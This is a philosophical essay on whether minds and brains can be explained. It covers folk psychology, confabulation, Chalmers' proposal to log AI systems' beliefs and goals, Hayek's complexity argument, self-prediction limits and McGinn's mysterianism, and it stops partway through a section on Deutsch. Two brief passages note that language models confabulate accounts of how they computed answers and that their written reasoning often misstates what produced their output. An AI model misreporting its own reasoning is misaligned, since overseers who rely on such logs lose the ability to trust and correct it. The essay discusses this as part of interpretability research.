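Two of Dennett's frames have 25 per cent noise, and the bars are still plainly visible in them. At 50 per cent, describing the frame as bars with errors is no shorter than listing every dot, so by his test there is no pattern, even though the printer started from bars.

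A description that leaves out the exceptions is often good enough. A gambler who bets on the next dot using only the bars, in a frame with 25 per cent noise, wins three times in four. A rival may find some order in what the first gambler treats as noise and win more often, but he has to work harder for each bet. Dennett thinks both have found real patterns, because both make money from their bets.

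He then applies the test to people. Descriptions in terms of belief and desire predict what people do far better than chance, with a tiny fraction of the effort of tracking their particles, so they describe a real pattern in behaviour. Dennett thinks this is all it takes for beliefs to be real. He compares them to centres of gravity. A boat's centre of gravity is not a physical part of the boat, but its position helps determine whether the boat capsizes.

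One objection is that the test credits too many things with beliefs and goals. London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett sometimes takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a remedy, the "unity condition", which allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A person who wants to be warm may shut a window, put on a coat or move to Spain, and it is hard to see what connects these actions except the desire. For a thermostat, "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" is as short as any account of what it wants, so with the condition added, Dennett's emphasis on short descriptions would rule it out.

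### Starting from scratch with a stranger

Ascribing beliefs is easiest when people can tell us what they believe. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker whose language she does not know at all, a task he called radical interpretation. What a speaker says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, but the interpreter can observe only his words. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining, he may mean that it is raining and believe it, or he may mean that it is snowing and be wrong about the weather. Any translation, however absurd, will fit if the interpreter ascribes strange enough beliefs to Kurt.

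Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, such as the weather where he is standing. This lets her hold his beliefs fixed while she works out what his words mean. She can then use those meanings to find where his beliefs differ from hers.

The principle can seem too generous, because people are often wrong. Davidson replied that an interpreter can recognise an error only against a background of agreement. If Kurt were wrong about whether rain is wet, falls from clouds and fills puddles, the interpreter would have no reason to think that his belief was about rain. This is a convincing reply to the idea that a person might be wrong about nearly everything, but it doesn't settle how much error to allow in a particular case. Another philosopher, Richard Grandy, suggested in the same year that interpreters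 should attribute the errors they would have made in the speaker's place. On this view, a thirsty traveller who walks towards a mirage wrongly believes there is water ahead, which is surely correct.

Two interpreters might both follow these principles and still disagree. Davidson thought this no more troubling than having two temperature scales, since 32 °F and 0 °C are the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can go deeper. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently but predict her behavior about equally well for years. Brown now predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Dennett says, Jones may fairly attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There may be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

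That is hard to accept when so much depends on it. Dennett grants that a close enough look at Ella beforehand might have favoured Brown, but replies that this would mean switching from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. Anyone worried about Ella would want to make that switch.

### The case for abolishing beliefs

Paul Churchland thinks a close enough look at the brain may reveal no beliefs. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argues that folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires, is a radically false theory that a finished neuroscience will replace.

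His first premise is that folk psychology is a theory. It has laws, such as "anyone who fears that p wants it not to be the case that p". Another is that someone who wants p, and believes that doing q would bring p about, will do q if she can, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way. These laws have the same form as the laws of physics, but with propositions in place of numbers. A theory can seem natural and still be false, like the theory that the heavens turn around the Earth every day.

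Churchland then makes three complaints against this everyday theory of the mind. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how anyone catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and its scope has shrunk, since people no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. And it has no visible connection to the sciences that do explain the body, from chemistry to neuroscience. He concludes that neuroscience may well replace it as chemistry replaced alchemy, though he claims only to have shown that we should take the possibility very seriously.

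Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Folk psychology was never really a theory of sleep, so its failure to explain sleep doesn't count against it. His point about learning is better. An infant learns a great deal before she has any language, including how to form and use beliefs that sentences could express, so manipulating such beliefs can't be the whole of how she learns. The charge that folk psychology has stagnated seems overstated, because economists and statisticians have developed belief and desire into credence and utility, using mathematics that didn't exist in Sophocles' time.

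Others reject the first premise. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, grant that the argument is valid but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Some philosophers hold that it describes an ideal of rational thought, so people's lapses don't refute it, just as bad sums don't refute arithmetic. Churchland answers that many of its laws don't describe an ideal. For example, people are shattered when they learn that what they wanted with all their heart will not happen, but nobody thinks they ought to be.

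Dennett, in reply, accepts that neuroscience will predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise. But a neuron-by-neuron description is like the dot-by-dot list, accurate but almost useless to anyone who needs an answer quickly. To replace folk psychology, neuroscientists would need a description that was both better and nearly as short. The only reason Churchland has given to expect one is the general progress of science, so Dennett's argument is stronger on this point.

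### Beliefs as inner causes

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, agreed with Churchland that folk psychology makes claims about what is inside the head, but he thought the claims were largely true. If two people on different continents agree by telephone to meet at a certain café in a month's time, anyone who overhears them can predict where they will be, which no physicist could do using physics alone. Fodor argued that such success would be a miracle unless people really had inner states that represent things like the meeting and cause what they do. He held that these states are sentences in an inner code, a "language of thought", and that the brain reasons by operating on their form, as a calculator adds by operating on digits.

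He also argued from the fact that people who can think one thought can think related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat, for example, can think that the cat chased the dog. We should expect this if thoughts have parts that the brain can rearrange, but it would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a separate, unstructured state.

Fodor also has an answer to Churchland's complaint about isolation. He holds that beliefs are functional states, defined by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of. A theory of beliefs therefore need not match neuroscience, just as a theory of addition need not mention the gears in an old cash register. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have said the same. If the alchemist had defined being "ensouled by mercury" as a disposition to shine and to melt when heated, no discovery about atoms could have refuted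 him, but alchemy would still have been a terrible theory. The reply shows that a theory can't be defended just by making it abstract, but Fodor still has his argument from success, which the alchemists could not have made nearly as well.

Dennett thinks the success has another explanation. He made a second set of frames with a program that scattered black dots around five centres, so that the bars had blurred edges. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window at random on the frame and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. Sharp bars gradually appeared, although the program had never printed any. Similarly, Dennett suggests, the brain's processes may be messy and continuous, and beliefs may look crisp because people have to report them in separate words. The brain could then fit a description in terms of beliefs without having them written inside it, just as a bird's wing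 works by the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

Behaviour alone may not decide between them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. We could predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance, though nothing in it reasons, just as the two sorting programs produced the same result for every list while taking different steps. One reply is that no such table could fit into the universe, so a machine that talked well would need some shorter method. But anyone who gives that reply already accepts that what happens inside the machine matters.

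*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Li's team also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the colour of the piece on each square from the network's activations. When they changed the activations so that a probe read white instead of black on one square, the network's moves changed to suit a white piece there. So the network had inner states that carried something like the content "black on e4" and affected its moves. This supports Fodor's claim about inner causes, but not his further claim that these causes are sentences.

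### Reasons given and causes at work

People can give misleading answers when asked which beliefs and desires caused their actions, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. At a stall in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

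In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, one of which was "ocean" and "moon". Later they were asked to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such questions, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs might have had an effect. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than could have been influenced.

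People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the extract without it predicted almost the same effect, and they can't have been remembering the influence of a description they hadn't read. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were relying on a shared theory of what moves readers. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is one that anybody would have guessed.

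Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and introspection with reasoning after the fact. The objection is partly right, because only a comparison of many shoppers reveals the effect of position, so no shopper could have found it by looking inward. But it doesn't explain why the shoppers so confidently gave reasons that could not distinguish identical stockings.

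Split-brain experiments show the same thing more starkly. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right half, which controls the left hand and in most people cannot produce speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not received the picture of the snow, but when asked why he made these choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

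Psychologists call this confabulation, which means inventing reasons and sincerely believing them. Only a few split-brain patients have taken part in such studies, and their brains were unusual before the surgery, so we can't infer from the experiments how often healthy people confabulate. Language models also produce false accounts of how they work, for instance when asked how they added two numbers.

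We can still explain the shopper's choice by her beliefs and desires. She wanted the best stockings, believed that the pair on the right was the best, and chose it, but she was wrong about why she believed it. Folk psychology may therefore be good at predicting what people will do given their beliefs, but poor at explaining how they came to hold them. Where it ignores details that often matter, such as the order of goods on a table, it is what programmers call a leaky abstraction.

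### A log of thoughts

An interpreter who distrusts what people say could try to work out their attitudes from their inner workings. The philosopher David Lewis described such a task in a 1974 reply to Davidson. Given every physical fact about a man called Karl, the interpreter must work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis did not consider this a real-life task, since nobody has that much information about a person. Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly that much information about a trained network. In 2025 he proposed that they attempt the task on such networks, and he called this propositional interpretability.

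The aim is to build a "thought logger", a program that takes a network's weights and activations, and relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the network's most important attitudes as they change. In Chalmers' example, a chess program's log would show the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller version would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that were its reasons and to the mechanism that produced it.

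A list of circuits and features would not tell us which proposition a network represents or what attitude it takes toward that proposition. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know the attitude. If a system represents a certain group as often being refused loans, it matters a great deal whether the system believes this happens or aims to make it happen.

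Chalmers expects the work to take decades, and no current method comes close. To use a probe, researchers must decide in advance which proposition to look for and know when it is true, which is easy in Othello and hard in ordinary life. Probes also work for states like belief, but it isn't clear how to train one for goals. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into millions of possible features, can find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. In one small artificial world, Feng and colleagues decoded which name went with which country, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is an unreliable log because it often misstates what produced the answer.

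Philosophers also disagree about what gives an inner state its content. On some theories, content depends on the state's causes, so a state represents cats if cats usually cause it. On others, it depends on the state's effects, such as making the system talk about cats or search for them. Causes seem to explain the content of perceptions better, while effects seem to work better for abstract ideas such as democracy, though effects often fit several interpretations. On many theories, content also depends on the surroundings. If the clear liquid in someone's world were not H₂O, her thoughts about "water" would not be about our water, even if her brain were just like ours.

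Chalmers answers the objection that machines have no minds, and hence no beliefs, by saying that the log could record "generalised" attitudes, which require no mind. A thermostat has them because it represents one temperature and aims at another. The project can therefore continue without settling whether a network understands anything. Dennett's problem with Ella remains, however, because two loggers might predict a system equally well and disagree about what it wanted. So does Churchland's worry that the true categories might be nothing like belief and desire. Chalmers allows that researchers may have to invent new categories, and new notation for propositions that no human language can express.

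### What a full understanding would contain

For Davidson, we would fully understand a person's mind if we could interpret everything she says and does in a way that makes her largely reasonable, and a map of her neurons would add nothing to that understanding. Dennett would accept any description that predicts her behavior well enough for its length. He would expect more than one such description, and would look to the brain to explain why each one works and where it fails.

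For Fodor, understanding a mind would mean knowing its inner sentences and the steps by which one leads to another. This would be part of understanding the brain, roughly what Marr called its algorithm, and someone could finish it without knowing much about cells. Churchland treats understanding the mind and understanding the brain as one task. A finished neuroscience would complete it, and people might eventually learn to describe their own thoughts in its terms.

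Chalmers thinks there are usually several good explanations of the same thing. A complete log of a system's attitudes would give its reasons, and an account of its algorithm might predict its behavior better. He would still not call the log a complete explanation of a conscious being, because it leaves out what the being's experiences are like. Thomas Nagel argued that we could not learn this about a bat from any objective description.

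## Whether a brain can explain itself

We have to use our brains to study the brain, and some people think this alone makes full understanding impossible. A popular saying gives the reason: if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. Many people credit the biologist Lyall Watson instead, but the earliest examples O'Toole found that mention Watson date from 1980. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who was a child in 1938. The father is the most likely source, though the only evidence for the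 date is his son's recollection some forty years later.

The saying assumes that a mind must be more complex than anything it understands. The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove it.

### The argument from complexity

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek set out a theory of how nerve cells could produce a mind, and near the end he argued that nobody could ever complete the theory in detail. Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, finds a first version of this argument in a 1943 essay, where Hayek attacked psychologists and philosophers who wanted to explain human action in purely physical terms, without words such as "concept" or "purpose".

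1. To explain something is to classify it. We sort its parts into kinds, and model how things of those kinds behave together.
2. Anything that classifies must be more complex than each thing it classifies.
3. So nothing can fully explain a thing as complex as itself.
4. So no brain can fully explain its own workings.

The claim about classification comes from his theory of perception. He thought two events look alike to us if our nervous system responds to them in the same way. Scientists then regroup these events into more useful classes, as chemists do when they distinguish two liquids that look identical but react differently.

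He supports the claim about complexity by counting. He measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a classifier's by the number of classes it can tell apart. Suppose objects differ in n yes-or-no properties. A single object has at most n of them, but there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and the classifier needs a different response to each. With ten properties, it needs 1,024 responses. Similarly, each plank in a sawmill has only one length, but a machine that sorts planks must respond differently to many lengths.

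Hayek thinks we can explain the principle on which the brain works, but not its workings in detail. Similarly, someone can understand how a clock makes its hands turn at a steady speed without being able to predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run before it is built. We may also know how waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of the next wave at a given spot in the ocean. Hayek believes his own book sketches an explanation of the brain's principle. He rules out a detailed explanation, which would let us predict particular thoughts and replace talk of beliefs and purposes with talk of physical events.

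Hayek thought we could not get around this by explaining one thought at a time, because each thought is defined by its relations to all the others. He concluded that people will always have to explain one another in mental terms. Churchland expected the opposite, but Hayek reached his conclusion without claiming that a mind is more than physical processes.

Hayek later extended the restriction to economics and other sciences of complex phenomena. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls the obstacle there a data problem, because nobody could hope to collect enough facts to fill in the models. This claim is more modest than Hayek's claim about the brain, which he considered a matter of logic.

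He allowed two exceptions to this limit. A more complex brain might explain ours, though not itself. And people who knew only the principle of how the brain works might build a machine that reproduced its workings and predicted what the brain would do.

### Testing the premise

One of Hayek's own examples shows what is wrong with the claim about complexity. He imagines a calculator whose highest number is 999,999,999 and points out that it cannot display how many different calculations it can perform. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that it can add to get just one total, 999,999,999. Counting the pairs for every possible total gives exactly 250,000,000,000,000,000, which has twice as many digits as the display can hold. But a calculator that uses powers of ten can show this number as 2.5 × 10¹⁷. A machine may therefore have room for a short description of what it can do,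 even if it could never list it all.

The count also compares two different things, the range of results a classifier can give and the single result it gives for one object. By Hayek's measure, a kitchen scale that can show thousands of weights is more complex than anything placed on it, because each object has only one weight. Yet the scale can weigh another scale of the same model. Hayek could fairly reply that weighing a thing does not fully explain it. But a full explanation of one brain need not distinguish it from every other brain that could have existed, and his count is about classifiers that must make all those distinctions.

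It may still seem that nothing could contain a complete description of itself. A program that prints "hello" contains that word and an instruction to print it, so the program is longer than its output. A program that printed its own full text would apparently have to be longer than itself. Hayek describes a similar regress, in which a complete picture of the world has to include the picture, a picture of the picture, and so on without end.

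Programmers avoid the regress by using one piece of text twice. The same trick works in English:

Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this does two things.

1. She writes out the quoted words, which gives the part before the quotation marks.
2. She writes them again in quotation marks, which gives the rest.

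She has now written the whole instruction. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read as instructions for making proteins and also copy without reading.

In 1938, at about the time of Pugh's remark, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now called the recursion theorem. Suppose that f is any computation that takes the text of a program and some input x. Then there is a program p that does the same computation on its own text:

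result of running p on x = f(p, x).

The proof uses the same trick.

1. For any program text t, let s(t) be the text of a program that takes an input x and runs t on the pair (t, x). Making s(t) from t requires only copying and pasting.
2. Write a program q that takes a pair (t, x) and computes f(s(t), x).
3. Let p be s(q).

When p runs on x, it runs q on the pair (q, x). That gives f(s(q), x), and since s(q) is p, the result is f(p, x). So a program does not need to be more complex than itself to count its own characters, search its own text for errors, or simulate its own first thousand steps.

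A small machine can also simulate a much larger one. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine if it has a description of that machine and enough memory. We can picture a clerk with a few fixed habits and a long roll of paper. The paper holds the larger machine's rules, the contents of its memory and its current state. The clerk repeats three steps.

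1. Read the current state and the symbol the larger machine is looking at.
2. Search the list for the rule that covers this case.
3. Write the symbol that the rule requires, and update the state and position.

If the larger machine has a million rules, the clerk needs more paper and time, but no new habits. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky published a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so it needs at most 28 rules. Its method is slow and roundabout, but with enough memory it can do anything a modern computer can.

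None of this shows that people can understand brains. A program that prints its own text doesn't understand it, and the clerk, like the operator of Padamsey's simulated brain, can reproduce everything without explaining any of it. But the premise that complexity alone makes the task impossible is false as a general claim about describing or predicting a system.

A weaker claim about memory is true. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot record everything in that memory, item by item, and still have room to think about it. However much information a brain stores, nobody could memorise their own brain molecule by molecule. An explanation has to be short enough to fit into the available memory, or some of it has to be written down.

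Hayek sometimes referred to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable, provided a machine could check which statements are axioms. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, considers the connection only an analogy or metaphor. The analogy is also awkward, because Gödel's proof depends on arithmetic's ability to describe its own formulas and proofs.

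### Predicting one's own next act

Hayek also makes an argument that does not depend on complexity. He says that a person explaining why she reached a conclusion would have to act on her knowledge and at the same moment know what had determined it, and he calls this nonsense. This seems too strong. Someone may know that she distrusts dogs because one bit her as a child, and go on distrusting them. It is true, however, that no system can always predict its own next act and then be free to act on the prediction.

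The simplest example is a lamp that does the opposite of whatever anyone tells it that it will do.

| Prediction someone gives the lamp | What the lamp does |
|---|---|
| "You will be on" | Goes off |
| "You will be off" | Goes on |

An electrician could build this lamp in minutes, and a bystander who sees which prediction is entered can always tell what the lamp will do. But if she enters her own answer as the prediction, it will be wrong.

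Suppose the lamp's own circuits could always work out in advance what it was about to do. The electrician could connect their output to the part that does the opposite of what they predict. The prediction would then be wrong, so no such circuits can exist. By Kleene's theorem, a program can have its own text, so someone could still write one that simulates itself to find out what it will do and then does the opposite. But the simulated program also begins by simulating itself, and so does the one inside that, so the program never produces a prediction and the lamp never changes.

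A prediction can remain correct even after the people it concerns learn of it. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can, under fairly general conditions, publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it. Suppose that some voters prefer an underdog, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 60 per cent minus a fifth of the forecast share. A forecast of 60 per cent would produce a result of 48 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct. The lamp has no such middle value, so every forecast given to it fails.

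The physicist Donald MacKay applied this kind of reasoning to human choice in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the brain works entirely by physical causes and that any change in what we believe changes the brain. A scientist with complete knowledge of a woman's brain might write down what it will do when she chooses between tea and coffee. The prediction may be correct if she never sees it, but if she reads and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist calculated from.

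He could try to correct for this by writing a version that will be true if she believes it. But that version describes a brain that believes it, so if she rejects it, it is false and she is not mistaken. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of her choice that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

MacKay's argument is narrow. The scientist and anyone he tells can still predict her choice correctly, as long as she doesn't hear the prediction. The argument doesn't show that her choice has no causes. It is also stronger for a full description of her brain than for a rough prediction. If she can't stand coffee, "you will have tea" may be true whether or not she believes it.

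In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a limit on what an observer can measure about a system that includes the observer. For example, three lamps, each on or off, have eight possible states. If two of the lamps must record the state of all three, they can form only four patterns, so at least one pattern must correspond to more than one state of the whole. Breuer's theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

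The theorem concerns exact knowledge of every possible present state of a whole system, by an observer who is part of it. An outside observer may be able to tell all the states apart, and an inside observer may still identify some of them. The theorem also sets no limit on learning the laws by which the system works. Someone who knew those laws thoroughly would understand the brain far better than anyone alive, even if she could not say what each of her own neurons was doing at this instant.

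### One brain, another brain and a library

These limits matter much less when one person studies another. A neurologist is outside her patient's brain, so Breuer's theorem does not apply, and she can avoid MacKay's problem by keeping her predictions to herself. Hayek's argument would still apply if we accept his premise about complexity, because the patient's brain is as complex as her own. She can also learn how her own brain works by studying other people's, just as a surgeon with appendicitis knows about her appendix from other people's.

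A difficulty returns if two people try to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. They cannot both predict each other perfectly, because one of them has to lose. But this limit applies to opponents trying to outwit each other, and a patient is not usually trying to outwit the neurologist.

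Self-reference also does not account for the failures we already have. Researchers still cannot fully explain large trained networks or the 300-neuron worm, even though they study both from outside and the worm is vastly simpler than they are.

*Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory from the brain to science, and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of what individual scientists contribute. By Hayek's own measure, a scientific community with books and computers should be more complex than any one of its members. His premise would therefore allow the community to explain a single brain in detail, though not to explain itself fully.

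But a community can have an explanation that none of its members understands. Yarkoni thinks this is already happening. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that neuroscientists know a thousandth of what there is to know about the brain. To learn the rest in 200 years, they would need to increase their knowledge by only 3.5 per cent a year, since 1.035²⁰⁰ is roughly 1,000. He finds that rate quite believable, but he doesn't think any one neuroscientist would then feel she understood the brain, because nobody could absorb it all. Scientists would keep asking questions that others had already answered, without recognising the answers.

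Yarkoni's main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing particular to do. He argues that we know fairly well what it does, although most researchers who study it say that nobody knows. It is active when people remember their own lives, imagine the future, think about others or worry about what they have to do, which are the things people tend to think about when left alone. Researchers who want a single core function behind this list may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

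He compares it to general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have spent a century looking for a single cause. But as Godfrey Thomson pointed out long ago, there need not be one. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities, and each test score is the sum of a random 50 of them. Any two tests will have about 25 abilities in common, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, even though none of the abilities is general. A complete explanation would then be a long list of abilities, which would probably disappoint anyone hoping for a single cause.

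Yarkoni argues convincingly that a question can seem open only because we dislike the answer. But the example doesn't show that the default mode network is such a case, because either a single cause or several unrelated ones can produce a pattern like this. His prediction about individuals is also less secure than it looks. Human memory has not grown since 1800, but a chemistry student today understands more than any chemist did then, partly because the periodic table replaced many separate facts. How much one neuroscientist could understand therefore depends on how far someone can condense what others find.

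Yarkoni imagines a case where nobody can make an explanation short enough for a human to follow. In the late 23rd century, an artificial intelligence tries to explain to a human neuroscientist how it works. He keeps asking for the core principle, and it keeps answering that there isn't one in the sense he means. To follow the real explanation, he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once. The AI can offer only a poor approximation, and only after six or seven years of lessons in a kind of mathematics for less advanced minds. His problem is limited mental capacity, whereas the philosopher Colin McGinn suggests that humans may lack the concepts to understand consciousness. A library wouldn't help the neuroscientist much, because he could look up any of the pieces but would still have to think about them all together.

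## Whether some concepts lie beyond human grasp

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argued that humans will never understand how the brain produces conscious experience. He wrote that our descendants would still be unable to understand it with frontal lobes of any size, as long as they formed concepts the way we do.

### McGinn's argument

McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a concept of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. More evidence wouldn't help a monkey, because it can't form the concept of an electron. Electrons still exist, so a mind's closure to a property doesn't make that property any less real.

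His argument about consciousness runs roughly as follows.

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces experience.
2. We could form a concept of P only by introspection, which means looking inward at our experience, or by perceiving the brain and reasoning from what we perceive.
3. Introspection cannot give us the concept.
4. Perceiving the brain, and reasoning from what we perceive, cannot give it to us either.
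5. So P exists, but we are closed to it.

He supports the first premise by comparing consciousness with life. Living things came from lifeless matter, and we assume this happened naturally whether or not anyone can say how. He rejects the alternative, that it was a miracle.

The premise about introspection is easy to accept. A woman with a toothache knows directly what the pain is like, but she can't tell from the pain that it depends on neurons, let alone how.

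The premise about perception needs more argument. A surgeon can see a brain's shape and colour, but not the patient's toothache. McGinn says that our senses show us things arranged in space, and that no spatial arrangement we can imagine would make it clear why there is any pain. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't perceive, but he thinks they do so by extending their concepts of things they can perceive, as when they thought of molecules as very small objects. They also introduce such things only to explain their observations. If they observe only physical events in a brain, physical causes will be enough to explain them, and they will never have a reason to introduce P.

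This last step is the weakest. Scientists who study consciousness observe brains, but they also ask people what they feel. A scientist who has had toothaches knows what a report of one is about, and she wants a theory that covers the pain as well as the sound, even though McGinn could say that the report is just another physical event. McGinn also admits that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection, and he uses this to imagine a quite different mind, perhaps God's, that could understand P purely mathematically. But humans already have mathematics, and physicists have used it to form concepts, such as the spin of an electron, that don't resemble anything visible. So the second premise may leave out a source of concepts that we have.

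In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking the problem insoluble conflict with his claim that a natural solution exists. The fourth premise seems open to this objection. If no property that helps to explain physical events could explain experience, it is hard to see what makes P an ordinary natural property.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) offers another reply. McGinn relies heavily on the fact that no property we can think of would remove our sense of mystery. But people can state, test and use a theory that never feels satisfying, as physicists do with quantum mechanics, and a correct theory of consciousness might be like that.

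### Bats and mazes

McGinn's argument builds on Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Many bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries, and presumably there is something it is like to perceive the world this way. We could learn everything about a bat's ears and neurons without finding out what that experience is like. Imagining ourselves hanging upside down in an attic would only tell us what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel concluded that there are probably facts that humans have no concepts to express.

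Nagel left open the possibility that the mind-body problem can be solved. He suggested that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to those who cannot have them, such as sight to someone blind from birth. McGinn doubts that the idea is coherent, and thinks that even if it is, it would not explain how experience depends on the brain.

McGinn also uses the bat in an argument of his own. He claims that to understand a theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences, we would have to know what those experiences are like, and we can't. By his own account, this rules out only a general theory, not one limited to human experience. It may not even rule out a general theory, since a biologist can understand how a bee's eye detects ultraviolet light, and predict which flowers the bee can tell apart, without seeing what the bee sees.

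The linguist Noam Chomsky had a broader reason to expect limits. In 1975 he distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He held that children learn a language quickly from scattered evidence because their minds are built to expect certain kinds of grammar. He argued that a mind built to do some things well will do others badly, and he saw no reason why science should be an exception. In one of his examples, a rat can learn many mazes, but never one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

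### How much would be closed

Even if McGinn is right, most of the study of the brain is unaffected. He thinks we understand people's actions well through their beliefs and desires, and are "not entirely out of our depth" with language. He also suspects that the explanation of consciousness is quite simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before speech. On this view, we can understand memory, perception and movement, as well as the computations of a trained network.

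Chomsky suggested that what causes people to behave as they do may also be beyond human grasp. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor reports a further claim, that we can't fully explain how thoughts can be about things unless we solve the problem of consciousness. If that is right and we can't solve it, we can't have a complete account of what makes an inner state a belief about rain, which Chalmers' thought logger would need. But we could still find out what steps the brain takes when someone decides to pick up an umbrella.

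Dennett objected to the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand even the questions about them, whereas humans do understand questions about consciousness and free will. We know of no species that understands a question but cannot understand the answer, so the limits of monkeys are poor evidence of human limits.

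McGinn had already described a mind that could understand a question but not its answer. It works as David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, thought ours does, with every idea copied from something sensed or felt. Such a mind could notice that heating a sealed gas raises its pressure, and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. This mind is imaginary, and McGinn agrees that ours is not like it. A real example is someone blind from birth, who can ask what red looks like and can learn all of optics and the neuroscience of colour vision, but no answer will teach her what red looks like. Dennett's point is therefore strong for questions about how a brain works, but weaker for questions about what an experience is like.

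### Universal computers and universal explainers

David Deutsch goes further than Dennett, claiming in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this with the history of numerals. Tally marks and Roman numerals are practical only for fairly small numbers, but the small change to ten digits with place values let people write any number. Deutsch thinks humans crossed a similar threshold and rats did not, so we can't infer our limits from theirs.

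Part of his case rests on the universality of computation, which Turing's clerk illustrates. If every mind works by computation, then a person with enough paper and time could perform any computation that another mind can.

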